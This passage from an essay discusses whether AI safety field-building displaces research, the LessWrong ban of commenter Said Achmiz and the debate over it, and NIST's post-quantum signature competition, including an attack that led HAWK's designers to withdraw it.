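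One commenter added that direct work may teach a movement more, because people find out sooner whether they were right. A researcher may learn within weeks that an experiment has failed, while a recruiter may wait years to learn whether a student did anything useful, and may have recruited hundreds more in the same way by then. 80,000 Hours lists fast feedback as an advantage of field-building, since organisers can survey participants and improve the next course. But a survey at the end of a course records participants' opinions of it, and they may not yet know whether it will help them do good research.

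Another commenter told Wildeford that people usually neglect meta-work because direct work has more visible results. The commenter gave the example that most people once produced food, and societies became much richer as more people worked on better ways to produce it. Wildeford agreed about people in general but thought effective altruists had the opposite bias.

### Ten years of recruiting and research

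A simple example shows how much the case for recruiting depends on the growth rate and the deadline. A founder has ten years before AI systems become too capable for further research to help. Her group spends the first *r* years only recruiting, growing at a fixed rate *g* each year, and then everyone switches to research. The group produces (10 − *r*)(1 + *g*)^*r* person-years of research per founder.

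| Years spent recruiting | Person-years of research if the group doubles yearly | Person-years if it grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 160 | 15.3 |
| 6 | 256 | 15.3 |
| 8 | 512 | 11.9 |
| 9 | 512 | 7.5 |

If the group doubles every year, recruiting for eight years produces 51 times as much research as never recruiting. At 25% growth a year, the best plan produces only about 50% more research than never recruiting, and recruiting for nine years produces less. In general, another year of recruiting is worthwhile if the number of years left after it, multiplied by the growth rate, is more than one. A group that grows by 25% a year should therefore stop recruiting when another year of it would leave four years or fewer.

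If the group plans to recruit for eight years before starting research and the deadline arrives in year five, it will have done no research, however fast it grew.

The founder could allow for this risk. If she thinks the deadline is equally likely to come after five years or ten, and the group grows by 25% a year, her best fixed plan is to recruit for three years. That yields an average of 8.8 person-years of research, compared with 7.5 if she never recruits, a small gain for three years without research. If the group doubles every year, recruiting for eight years still yields the highest average, 256 person-years, but there is a 50% chance that the deadline comes before the group does any research.

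The example favors recruiting by assuming that every recruit is as good as the founder and that 256 people can do in two years whatever one person could do in 512 years. Some research can't be divided up like that, because each experiment depends on the one before. But real groups can recruit and do research at the same time, so they can grow somewhat without giving up research.

### How fast the field has grown

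The measured growth of AI safety is much closer to 25% a year than to doubling every year. McAleese estimated that the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that technical staff grew by 26% a year and non-technical staff by 71%, so the technical share fell from 75% to about 55%.

Some of the growth that suggests research is falling behind comes from better counting, because McAleese's later list included more organisations. The curves he fitted to the 2025 data give slower rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Those rates are probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. For example, he counted Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers from 2010. One reader who was in the field in 2015 thought there were at most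 30 researchers then, not the 50 or so that his model gave.

Current staff numbers are uncertain too. McAleese listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at 18. He also listed 25 non-technical staff at a Cambridge institute, but someone there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

His figures are also a poor guide to how much of the field is field-building, since his lists leave out BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups. By his figures, the number of technical researchers kept rising. If field-building displaced research, that number grew more slowly than it could have, which is much harder to detect than a fall.

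A field's past growth rate doesn't show how fast full-time recruiters could grow it, because most people in the field were doing other things. BlueDot's results suggest that a few recruiters can bring in many people. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, that amounts to nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each of BlueDot's seven staff.

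But nearly 1,000 people is close to McAleese's total for the whole field a year earlier. Either he missed a lot of people, BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety job, or both. Many of these people probably also attended a university group, a fellowship or a career advice session, so several organisations could claim each of them, as with Alice.

Training has since expanded. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), Kairos reports that over 20 research fellowships have started in the past few years and expects them to have 2,000 to 2,500 participants in 2026. That is at least three times the number of technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. There may not be enough jobs or supervisors for them all. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Pranjal Garg describes several months of mostly unsuccessful applications for research assistant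 jobs in AI safety.

One applicant's experience proves little, but if places really are scarce, the recruiting example no longer applies, because it depends on every recruit being able to start work. When new researchers are waiting for someone to supervise them, an experienced researcher who leaves to run an introductory course makes the queue longer and removes a possible supervisor. She would help more by managing researchers or starting an organisation that can employ them.

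### Kidd's case for founders

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, thinks too few people start organisations or build the field. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he argued that these people get less status than researchers and prolific writers. Researchers also tend to get better pay and easier access to the offices where funders and advisers spend their time. So a talented person who might have founded an AI safety organisation becomes a researcher, or leaves the field for a startup.

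Kidd declared an obvious conflict of interest, as a founder and field-builder, and admitted that he had less evidence for his views than he would like. He reported that applications from people who want to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year and applications from trainees even faster, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 25% a year, it would become about six times larger in that time. Growing tenfold would require 33% a year, and growing a hundredfold would require 78%.

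One commenter suspected that effective altruists undervalued field-building because they had taken Wildeford's warning too seriously. Others thought Kidd was wrong about what the field lacked. The longest reply pointed out that anyone who just wants a bigger field can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another large organisation, all of which can absorb plenty of people. Its author also wanted more organisations, but only if their founders understood the problem well enough to judge their own work. Unlike a startup with a bad product, which loses customers, an AI safety organisation with a bad research plan can survive for as long as its funders like it.

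The two also argued about whether rapid growth lowers quality. Kidd thought training programmes could simply keep their standards high, and said MATS had raised its standards each time it ran. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings of participants and other measures of technical ability rose. The critic was astonished, and claimed that half of recent participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. The low acceptance rate didn't reassure the critic, who expected more people to apply for the wrong reasons as the programme became more prestigious.

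Kidd said the claim about half the participants was wrong. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent programme said that a few of the recent participants didn't seem to have thought much about the danger, but most were very concerned. The same person said the early group had included more people who were extremely impressive, and also more who were very incompetent.

Kidd and his critic were partly judging by different standards. Mentors who mainly need a programmer will rate an excellent one highly, even if that person has no opinion about which experiments matter. Another commenter thought MATS had attracted people to easy problems and dropped mentors who worked on the real ones, though this turned out to refer to two mentors. The same commenter also called MATS the most impressively run organisation they had encountered. Their criticism is a version of Wentworth's complaint about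 looking under the streetlight, and if it is right, a field can grow by 25% a year while the work that matters hardly grows.

Recruits may also end up working on AI capabilities instead of safety. A commenter who helped MIRI with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 remembered one clear success, a participant who became interested in AI safety after their conversations. A few months later, that participant went to OpenAI to make its models more capable.

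### The 2026 case for capacity-building

Bergal has the best data on whether field-building changes what people do. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name without prompts the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%).

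Bergal acknowledged that the sample might be skewed. Some respondents came through the field-building organisations, and all of them knew that the survey was from a funder of such organisations. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had attended a university group and then chosen a career outside the field. The survey therefore shows that people in the field often credit these programmes, but not how often the programmes work or what the respondents would have done without them.

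Bergal went further than most supporters, arguing that many new hires at organisations such as Apollo Research and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research non-profit Redwood Research, didn't know how many could do this, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt preferred that people doing object-level work spend more of their time helping with capacity-building, which would avoid the all-or-nothing choice in the recruiting example.

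Several readers questioned whether recruiting is worthwhile if time is very short. Bergal replied that it is, except perhaps among schoolchildren, because many recruits, even some university students, do useful work within a year. This is a good answer if their work stays useful. But one commenter guessed that half of the people who started on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' own ability to do research. A year of training might be too long for those people.

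Some people also worried that capacity-building helps companies build dangerous AI sooner. Someone from MATS answered that its former participants hold about eight safety jobs for every job advancing AI capabilities. But that ratio doesn't rule this out if Nielsen is right that a lot of safety work speeds up dangerous capabilities. One reader blamed earlier capacity-building for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Habryka replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm must also count the benefits of a community that had worried about AI for years before most people noticed it. He still thought it quite plausible that the net effect had been bad.

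So far, field-builders have mostly recruited researchers rather than more field-builders. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that about 300 people will attend non-research fellowships in 2026, compared with roughly 2,000 at research fellowships. Kairos and Constellation are now trying to change that. Kairos, which has raised $50 million, considers the shortage of non-technical people the main limit on the field's growth. In the summer of 2026, the two organisations brought 27 generalists to Berkeley for three months. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* lists projects such as workshops for professionals considering a career change, support for university groups, and some tools for research.

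A donor who funds this residency is several steps from any research. The residency trains an organiser, who helps a university group, which interests a student, who may get into a fellowship and then find a job. Wildeford worried about chains like this. Funding the residency may still be a good use of money, because one capable organiser can help dozens of students, but someone should check how many of those students go on to do research.

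MATS has so many applicants that it must reject some who are almost indistinguishable from those it accepts. It could estimate part of what the programme adds by following both groups for three years and comparing how many work in AI safety, what they produce, and how many work on making AI more capable. This would be a much better measure than the number of former participants with jobs.

### Aschenbrenner's complaint, three years on

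Aschenbrenner complained in 2023 that nobody was on the ball. He estimated that there were 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people doing other machine learning research. OpenAI had about 400 staff, and only about seven of them worked on aligning systems more capable than people. He distrusted theory and also complained of "too much idle talk".

His description of the research is now out of date because the field has since shifted to experiments. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts AI safety papers by topic, found that agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% of papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Work on attacking models, defending them and limiting what they can do rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages may rest on only a few dozen papers, but a change this large is hard to dismiss.

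McAleese's count of technical AI safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, but one of his readers estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers that Aschenbrenner complained about has probably got worse.

### Whether strategy debate displaces research

Field-building takes people away from research for years at a time, while strategy debate mostly takes hours from people who usually keep their research jobs. We can therefore learn little about one from evidence about the other.

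The little evidence available suggests that new researchers don't spend too long on strategy. Kidd told his critic that MATS had run strategy workshops and reading groups many times, and that they attracted much less interest than its seminars. He would bet that the average participant now spends far more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier. He considered this an improvement, while his critic complained that participants lost interest when strategy came up. Established researchers may behave differently, and so may regular users of forums, where arguments about comment rules also take up time.

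Some strategy debate also makes research better. Suppose 600 researchers each spend two hours of a 40-hour week on it. That takes 5% of their time, the equivalent of 30 full-time researchers. They would make up for the lost time if the debate made their remaining work a little over 5% more valuable, for instance by persuading some of them to abandon projects that wouldn't have helped. If the debate only confirmed what everyone already planned to do, they would not make up for it.

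One commenter on Bergal's post rejected research as the right measure. The commenter thought that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and most comes from helping others understand the situation and what might reduce the danger. Anyone who agrees should be pleased if a researcher puts down an experiment to write a clear explanation for politicians, while people who think the field is short of tested methods will see that as a loss.

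Finding out whether debate displaces research requires knowing what people would otherwise have done with the time. Counting strategy posts isn't enough, because a researcher who writes comments late at night may be giving up sleep or television. Showing that people publish less research in months when they argue more isn't enough either, because they may be arguing because an experiment has failed and they have nothing to publish.

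A few dozen researchers could record their hours in work diaries for several months, including a month with a major public controversy, to see whether the extra hours of argument came out of experiments or free time. MATS could also randomly invite half of its participants to a weekly strategy session. After a year, reviewers who didn't know who had been invited could compare how much research each half had finished and how much of it they thought was worth doing.

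## Comment rules and moderation on LessWrong and the EA Forum

Many alignment researchers stay away from the forums, so they lose no time to debates there. A LessWrong user learned at a research retreat that the vast majority of the alignment researchers there posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum. The user hadn't had a chance to ask them why, so *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019) lists guesses, including harsh criticism and downvotes but also the effort of writing, the wait between replies, and the risk of leaving a public record of being wrong.

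Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave one of the fullest answers. He said most readers shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that he didn't, which he called "viewpoint X". As he loosely described it, people with this viewpoint concentrated on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which are mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants. They preferred precision to methods that tolerate errors, and expected any idea to connect, step by step, to a full solution. Shah looked at about twenty recent posts on the AI Alignment Forum and thought they all came from this viewpoint, except for newsletters and a retrospective. In his own series on how AI systems might learn human values, the chapter that gave his real opinion got fewer upvotes than most of the material he wrote to prepare readers for it.

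Shah expected that a critical comment from someone who wanted that kind of precision would probably be useless to him, but that he would feel obliged to answer it. When the post's author suggested not feeling obliged, Shah replied that this was hard in practice. Elmore later made a similar complaint about effective altruism. Shah wasn't complaining of rudeness, and a rule against it wouldn't help, because a comment can be polite and competent but still useless to the person who gets it.

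Other people in the 2019 thread mostly talked about time. One found talking in person more valuable per minute than commenting, and worried that a quick comment with mistakes in it would look bad. Another didn't want votes to pull their research taste towards the LessWrong average. Shah said he and Alex Turner had once moved an argument from the comments to private messages, where they understood each other about five times faster, mainly because each could reply immediately. He doubted that even he could follow the messages two months later, so a newcomer would have learned little from them. One reader suggested hiring a secretary to take notes on researchers' conversations, partly so that the researchers could blame the secretary for anything silly in the notes.

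Everyone who answered was willing to comment on LessWrong, so their reasons may differ from those of people who never did. Still, if harshness was only one of several reasons, better comment rules could bring back only some of the missing researchers.

### Tools for authors and critics

LessWrong had already tried giving authors more control. In *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018), the site's team announced that authors could delete comments on their own posts and ban people from commenting there. Authors needed 100 karma to do this on their personal pages and 2,000 on the front page. They first had to choose a public moderation style. "Easy Going" authors delete only spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" authors try to enforce particular rules, and "Reign of Terror" authors delete whatever they find annoying or counterproductive.

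People on the site call this arrangement an archipelago because each author runs an island with its own rules. The team hoped that different cultures would compete on one website. It also wanted Yudkowsky's writing, and he was happy to republish it there only if he could delete comments.

An author who dreads one commenter can ban that person and keep posting, without persuading a moderator that the commenter did anything wrong. The possibility of a ban also gives commenters a reason not to wear authors out. But bans can mislead readers, because a post may lack serious objections either because it is sound or because its author banned the person who would have objected. Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter, raised this problem in the first discussion of the tools and asked for a public log of bans and deletions. The team liked the idea and built one.

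Wei Dai went further in 2025, arguing under the same announcement that author bans rely on authors' judgement of their critics when it is most likely to be biased. A moderator answered that a banned critic can still write a separate post, where more people may see the criticism. Wei Dai replied that a ban must discourage or hide some criticism, since otherwise authors would gain nothing from banning anyone. But an author may only want to stop reading the critic, which Ben Pace, another moderator, said was his own preference. He admitted that bans could suppress criticism, and suggested displaying critics' posts above the comments on the post they criticised.

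A rate limit caps how often someone can comment. A critic limited to three comments on a post can still report an error but can't keep an argument going for days, so they have a reason to make their best objection first. But the limit cuts off good arguments as well as bad ones. One LessWrong user objected that their best discussions with friends lasted about thirty exchanges.

LessWrong and the EA Forum both have a separate vote for agreement. Without it, someone defending an unpopular view can't tell whether a downvote means the argument was bad or the reader disliked its conclusion. The second vote makes dissent easier, at least for people who look at both numbers.

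The EA Forum also holds draft amnesty events, when authors publish drafts with a label warning readers that they are unfinished. The events are meant for people who would otherwise never post their drafts. A critic gains little by listing gaps that the author has already admitted, and the author needn't defend every sentence. The label helps less when an author is afraid of being wrong about the main point.

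These tools work best when a commenter breaks a rule or annoys only a few people. LessWrong's moderators spent about eight years dealing with a commenter who mostly kept to the rules but whom many authors found exhausting.

### The Achmiz case

Achmiz has commented on LessWrong since 2010. He built GreaterWrong, which is another way to read the site, and a website that hosts Yudkowsky's early essays. Pace once wrote that Achmiz had done more to keep LessWrong alive than anyone else outside MIRI and the organisation that runs the site. In comments, Achmiz asks authors to define their terms and give examples, and he says so when he finds an answer inadequate.

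Habryka, the head of LessWrong, made the final decision to ban Said Achmiz and set out the history in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). Achmiz received his first warning around 2017, after he commented that a debating technique's origin at the Center for Applied Rationality counted against it. Elizabeth, who later wrote about butterfly ideas, told him that he would have to change or face a ban. He answered that taking so much care over tone would make commenting more trouble than it was worth, and that he would rather not take part. He kept commenting in the same way, and the team didn't ban him then.

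In 2018 Pace officially warned Achmiz that he would be suspended for one month if he had a long exchange with another author in which he demanded a lot of explanation and offered little in return. Each later attempt to settle the matter produced another enormous discussion.

| When | What people were arguing about | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Achmiz's comments on a post, and Pace's warning | 32,000 |
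| A later New Year's holiday | Whether his style was bad for the site | 35,000 |
| 2023 | His conflict with Duncan Sabien | 64,000 |
| 2025 | An author's decision to ban him from commenting | 61,000 |

Together these come to 192,000 words. Habryka wrote about 40 of the comments in the New Year's thread, and estimated that he had spent around a hundred hours on Achmiz in almost every year since he took over the site.

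The 2023 conflict was between Sabien and Achmiz, two of the users whom other people complained about most. Sabien had written several posts about how people should argue, including *Killing Socrates*, and had blocked Achmiz from replying to them. Raymond Arnold, the moderator who handled the case, suspended both men until they agreed terms with the team. He also disliked the blocking, because he thought everyone should be able to comment on a post meant to change the whole site's norms, especially the person it is about.

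Arnold considered most of Achmiz's comments reasonable, and the first one or two on a post usually worthwhile, but thought they did harm when an exchange dragged on. Achmiz was therefore limited to three comments per post per week for three months. Arnold had also suggested a word limit, but someone pointed out that this would hardly restrain a commenter known for the one-word comment "Examples?" The writer Gwern defended that comment, saying that asking for examples was one of the skills LessWrong most lacked. Even Sabien agreed that asking for examples was good in itself, but he objected to people who spend nearly all their time asking others to do work.

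According to Habryka, Achmiz behaved better for a few months after the limit ended, then went back to calling for public disapproval of authors who banned their critics. In 2025, when an author banned him, Achmiz and others called that author a coward on Achmiz's own page. Habryka then banned him from the whole site for three years.

### Habryka's reasons

Habryka thinks forums tend to drift towards one of two extremes. In the first, which he calls the sneer attractor, people mock others without saying what is wrong. Each reader fills in a favourite complaint, so everyone seems to agree, and nobody is trying to build anything. In the second, the LinkedIn attractor, people praise one another in public and keep their disputes private, because each of them gains by protecting everyone else's reputation, so outsiders learn almost nothing about whom to trust.

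He thought that Achmiz helped keep LessWrong away from the LinkedIn extreme but also pushed it towards sneering. If sneering took over, he expected the site to die quietly, as fewer people tried out new ideas and fewer readers came to look for them.

In Habryka's account, a typical exchange began with Achmiz asking a question that made the author look careless if it went unanswered. The author would write a long reply, which Achmiz would call insufficient. After another round, the author would ask what standard the post had failed to meet. Achmiz would say that he was only discussing the subject and wasn't judging anybody. The author would give up, feeling disliked, and might never post again.

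Mathematicians also ask questions that could be either curious or hostile, and Habryka does not object to someone in a seminar asking how the speaker got from one step to the next. But people in a seminar can hear the tone, and they remember who keeps wasting their time. On a forum, readers come and go and threads stay open, which Habryka thought let Achmiz imply a judgement and then deny it indefinitely.

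Habryka also thought that authors couldn't just ignore the questions. In 2020 Achmiz had written that authors always have an obligation to answer simple requests for clarification, and that readers should regard an author who doesn't answer as ignorant. The moderators disagreed with Achmiz, but Habryka thought that most authors would never learn this.

Votes made the pressure worse. Many people vote on the first comment under a post, and they seldom downvote a question. Habryka believed that three replies further down, almost all the remaining voters were moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz, and that their votes all carried extra weight. The post's author would see the scores on Achmiz's replies go up and their own go down, and conclude that the LessWrong community sided with Achmiz. Habryka admitted he wasn't sure of this, because he doesn't look at who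 cast which votes.

Habryka's argument for a severe penalty comes from the economics of crime. If breaking a rule is worth *G* to someone and the chance of being caught is *p*, a penalty deters that person only if it exceeds *G*/*p*. When moderators catch one case in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. He applied this to veiled aggression, which is hard to prove. A commenter objected that the formula doesn't account for innocent people, and that offences which are hard to prove probably also produce more false convictions. Habryka agreed that he had left this out.

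He had considered other remedies. He thought author bans hadn't worked because Achmiz attacked the people who used them. A permanent warning label on Achmiz's profile would have seemed cruel. A panel of independent judges would have been expensive to recruit, and he expected its members to do the job half-heartedly because they wouldn't be answerable for how the site turned out.

### The case against the ban

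Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than a hundred posts on LessWrong, published an 18,000-word reply on 30 May 2026. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* starts from two opinions that Habryka had often heard and agreed with. Some people value LessWrong because it forces them to get their arguments together. Others find it unrewarding because commenters tear apart some minor point in a post they worked hard on. Davis argues that people can't have that benefit without that kind of criticism, because authors have to get their arguments together only if somebody points out the flaws in those arguments, and an error in a minor sentence can still mislead a reader.

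Davis gives an example from experience. Readers had misunderstood the end of a post that took months to write, so Davis emailed Achmiz a revision built around a clever analogy. Achmiz kept listing ways the analogy failed until Davis cut it, which made the post duller but clearer. Davis thinks a more tactful friend would have noticed how much Davis liked the analogy and said it was fine. One commenter drew the opposite lesson, that a clear passage does no good if people stop reading before they reach it.

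Habryka had also endorsed the principle that people don't own their reputations and that nobody has to go easy on an author who finds criticism hurtful. He associated this principle with Achmiz's supporters. Davis can't see how to reconcile it with banning someone because authors found his criticism hurtful.

The next objection is that Habryka never showed the criticisms were wrong. His main example was Achmiz's exchange with Benjamin Hoffman in 2018, under a post that used yeast as an example of how to explain things. Hoffman complained that the skills taught in schools have no connection to ordinary life, and also that they are unlike the skills people use in stories about time travel or Robinson Crusoe. Achmiz quoted the two passages and added only "Hm." He later explained that both kinds of story are fiction. When Hoffman said that his account of yeast would let a reader make cider, Achmiz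 linked to instructions with a warning that simple methods make bad cider.

Habryka presented these replies as dismissal and insinuation. Davis answers that the first question is whether the explanation would teach a person to make cider. If it wouldn't, Achmiz was right to call it insufficient, however discouraging that was to hear. Davis also found an old comment in which Habryka praised 750 words Achmiz had written in the same thread, although Achmiz was accused in the announcement of contributing little thought to the rest of the thread.

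Davis then checked who had complained. Habryka had written that many top authors gave Achmiz as a main reason for not posting, and had earlier named several of them. One was Scott Alexander, who told Davis that he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz and remembered no dealings with him. Habryka said that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz in about 2019, and Alexander was willing to take his word for it. Another was Jacob Falkovich, who had written in 2018 that his bad impression "flipped entirely to become positive" once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka thought this was consistent with his own claim, since Falkovich had at first been put off.

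Davis accepted that at least five authors disliked Achmiz's comments, but found only Sabien to be a clear case of someone who kept their writing off the site because of Achmiz. Two of the others had said they didn't favour a site-wide ban or that author bans seemed a good solution. In 2023, however, a moderator recalled complaints from seven established users outside the team, one of whom gave Achmiz as the reason for leaving. Habryka said he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors, because he had seen enough for himself. Davis replied that if one commenter threatens to kill a website, we should expect its authors to complain, so the number of complaints is evidence whether it is high or low.

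Davis's main practical objection is that authors could already ban Achmiz from their own posts. Eight people had done so, and the software enforced those bans whether he approved or not. If authors didn't know about the tool, Davis argues, the moderators could have publicised it. One supporter of the ban admitted in the comments to never having heard of the tool. Davis also sees nothing wrong with Achmiz using his own page to tell readers that he could no longer reply to an argument, or to complain about a feature of the website.

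Davis also thinks the complaint about veiled aggression hides the real complaint. Habryka had written that he could probably cope with open disdain, but when Davis wrote in 2025 that moderators were pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that remarks like that could get a person banned. Davis reasons that if neither polite questions nor open scorn is acceptable, the offence must be having a low opinion of the wrong people. The moderators may simply dislike both veiled and open contempt, which would be a consistent policy, though Habryka's remark about open disdain suggests a different one.

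Finally, Davis accuses the moderators of suppressing dissent. In September 2025 a user called Sting asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. The post had a score of 48 when Habryka removed it from the site's listings and moved it under his announcement. He said he wanted to avoid arguing the case again in post after post, which might take him another hundred hours. Davis considers a moderator's convenience a bad reason to hide a question about that moderator's decision. But Davis's own post stayed up, and readers on balance upvoted it.

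### How the moderators answered

Vaniver, who sits on the board of the organisation that runs LessWrong, wrote the fullest reply under Davis's post and denied having tried to refute the site's founding values. In Vaniver's account, Achmiz and Davis think that certain things, such as an author's reluctance to come back, should be given no weight when people decide how to criticise, while the moderators think they should be given some weight and that the argument should be about how much. Davis partly agreed, writing that the weight needn't literally be zero, but feared that people who talk about trade-offs soon stop aiming for the ideal.

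Vaniver's example was the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660. Vaniver argued that its members cared about manners because they needed people to keep attending meetings and sending in data. Davis had assumed that the society succeeded because of the experimental method, and pointed to its motto, which means "take nobody's word for it". Another commenter, who had read some of the original sources, thought the manners were meant to let a gentleman ask how someone had done an experiment, and report a different result, without calling him a liar and risking a duel.

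If that commenter is right, the Royal Society's example is evidence for politeness that makes checking easier, but not for politeness that discourages it. Vaniver admitted to relying mainly on one historian.

Anna Salamon, who used to run the Center for Applied Rationality, would have kept Achmiz, whose comments had done her more good than harm, but she supported the moderators' right to decide. She also offered reasons why author bans might not be enough. An author may see the need for a ban only after a long and tiring argument, and each new author would have to go through one. Achmiz could also go on criticising an author's posts from his own page, and the author might still feel obliged to reply. Salamon suggested banning him from everyone's posts by default and letting authors invite him back.

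One of Achmiz's critics complained that Achmiz and Davis discouraged authors from banning commenters by treating bans as a sign of weakness. Davis denied opposing the bans, but thought people should be free to criticise an author for using one, as they are on most websites.

Salamon also offered an explanation for why the arguments went so badly. People often use concepts that help them think but that they can't fully define. Achmiz would ask about such a concept as if he were a beginner, and the author would offer a rough definition meant to help a friendly reader get the idea. Achmiz would then test that definition as if the whole argument depended on it. If he had said at the start that he doubted the concept, the author could have replied that it was useful even though nobody had defined it properly.

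Another commenter distinguished two kinds of correction. In the first, somebody notices that a sum in a proof should start from 1, not 0. The proof still works, but the author is glad to know. In the second, a driver says the car needs filling with petrol, and somebody replies that only the tank needs filling. The commenter thought Achmiz's "Hm" was closer to the second kind. Davis suspected that many people who complain of pedantry don't want either kind of correction, and that authors have a strong incentive to call a serious objection a quibble.

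A user called jimmy rewrote Achmiz's comment to Hoffman so that it asked whether the argument fails once you notice that the stories are fiction, and then added, "What am I missing?" This version makes the same objection in a form Hoffman can answer, and admits that the critic may have misread him. It would have taken Achmiz a few more seconds to write, which is little extra work even by Davis's standards. A rule requiring critics to state their objection outright would probably have prevented more of these arguments than a rule about tone.

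### Whether the ban changed anything

Habryka and Davis disagree partly about values and partly about what will happen. If Habryka is right, authors who had stayed away should post more, and other commenters should keep finding errors, since he said that he and several others were more willing to criticise when threads didn't turn into ordeals. Davis expects the site to attract people who don't much care whether what they write is true. Wei Dai expected the amount of criticism to fall without its quality improving.

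The evidence so far is a handful of personal reports. One former reader said that fear of Achmiz was about an eighth of their reason for drifting away, and that they were now more likely to come back. Another user deactivated their account in protest at the ban. Davis, who used to write many posts only for LessWrong, now plans to publish posts on general topics elsewhere first. Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, had predicted that she would get about 5% less value from the site without Achmiz. A year later she thought the site had become less valuable to her, but wasn't sure how much the ban had contributed.

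Davis wrote nine months after the ban and didn't compare the number of posts or comments before and after it. Somebody could, because the records are public, and Davis used them to search for other posts that moderators had removed from the listings. Total numbers would be weak evidence of the ban's effect, because activity on LessWrong also depends on AI news and on how many machine-written posts the moderators reject. A better study would compare authors who often received comments from Achmiz with similar authors who seldom did.

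That group may be too small to show a modest effect. If 20 such authors each wrote about one post a month, they would produce about 240 posts a year, and the totals for two years would often differ by 20 or more by chance alone. If the ban raised their output by a tenth, or 24 posts, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance, though a doubling would be obvious.

To measure criticism, researchers could draw 100 posts from the year before the ban and 100 from the year after, and pay specialists to look for errors without seeing the dates or comments. They could then count how many of those errors LessWrong's readers had already reported. This would be more informative than counting critical comments, many of which may be wrong or repetitive. The specialists could also rate how useful each post was, giving a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the votes of the users who stayed.

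It would be hard to argue that the ban did harm if posting rose and readers caught as many errors as before, and hard to defend the ban if posting stayed flat and readers missed more errors. The hardest result to judge would be more posts with more undetected errors, because people would have to decide how many extra posts make up for an undetected error. The extra posts might be worth it for half-formed ideas that somebody will test before anyone relies on them. The ban ends in 2028, and if Achmiz returns, researchers could see whether any of these changes reverse.

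## Cryptography: public attack before adoption

Cryptographers can sometimes settle whether a criticism is right in a few hours by running the attack, whereas LessWrong's users argued for years about whether one commenter's criticisms were any good. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

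People who want harsher criticism of alignment proposals often cite cryptography, as Yudkowsky did in his dialogues on the security mindset. Critics in cryptography can end a project overnight. But designers know in advance what their schemes have to do, the organisers ask for attacks, and people wait years before relying on a new scheme.

### How the competition works

Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. A large enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run competitions since 2016 to find replacements. The first four algorithms NIST chose relied on hash functions and on structured lattices, which are very regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To depend less on structured lattices, NIST opened a second competition, for signatures only, in September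 2022.

NIST started by publishing what it wanted. According to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*, it wanted general-purpose signatures based on other mathematical problems, as well as signatures that are short or quick to check.

Teams then submitted complete designs. HAWK's included a specification, working code, the exact size of every key and signature, and a stated level of security. A critic with all this can start work without asking the designers what they meant. Many of the arguments about Achmiz began with that kind of question.

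After that, anyone can attack the schemes. In December 2025, Yi-Kai Liu of NIST sent the competition's public mailing list a *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, which encouraged people to try to break the schemes and to look for errors in their specifications and security proofs.

Designers may repair their entries along the way. HAWK's team had argued that anyone who could forge signatures could also solve a hard lattice problem. A publicly known symmetry would have let an attacker solve that problem on a technicality, so the team rewrote the problem to exclude it, according to the scheme's website, *Hawk*. Two other teams merged their entries into one.

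At the end of each round, NIST uses the public's findings and its own reviews to decide which entries continue.

| Date | What happened | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First round began | 40 |
| October 2024 | Second round began | 14 |
| May 2026 | Third round began | 9 |
| July 2026 | HAWK's designers withdrew it | 8 |

The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) reported that the third round was expected to last about two years. NIST would then have to draft a standard for any winner, collect comments and publish a final version. Dustin Moody of NIST estimated in *Ending of the 4th Round* (2025) that this would take about two years for HQC, an algorithm from the first competition. At that pace, a signature scheme submitted in 2023 would become a standard in about 2030.

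### Two breaks

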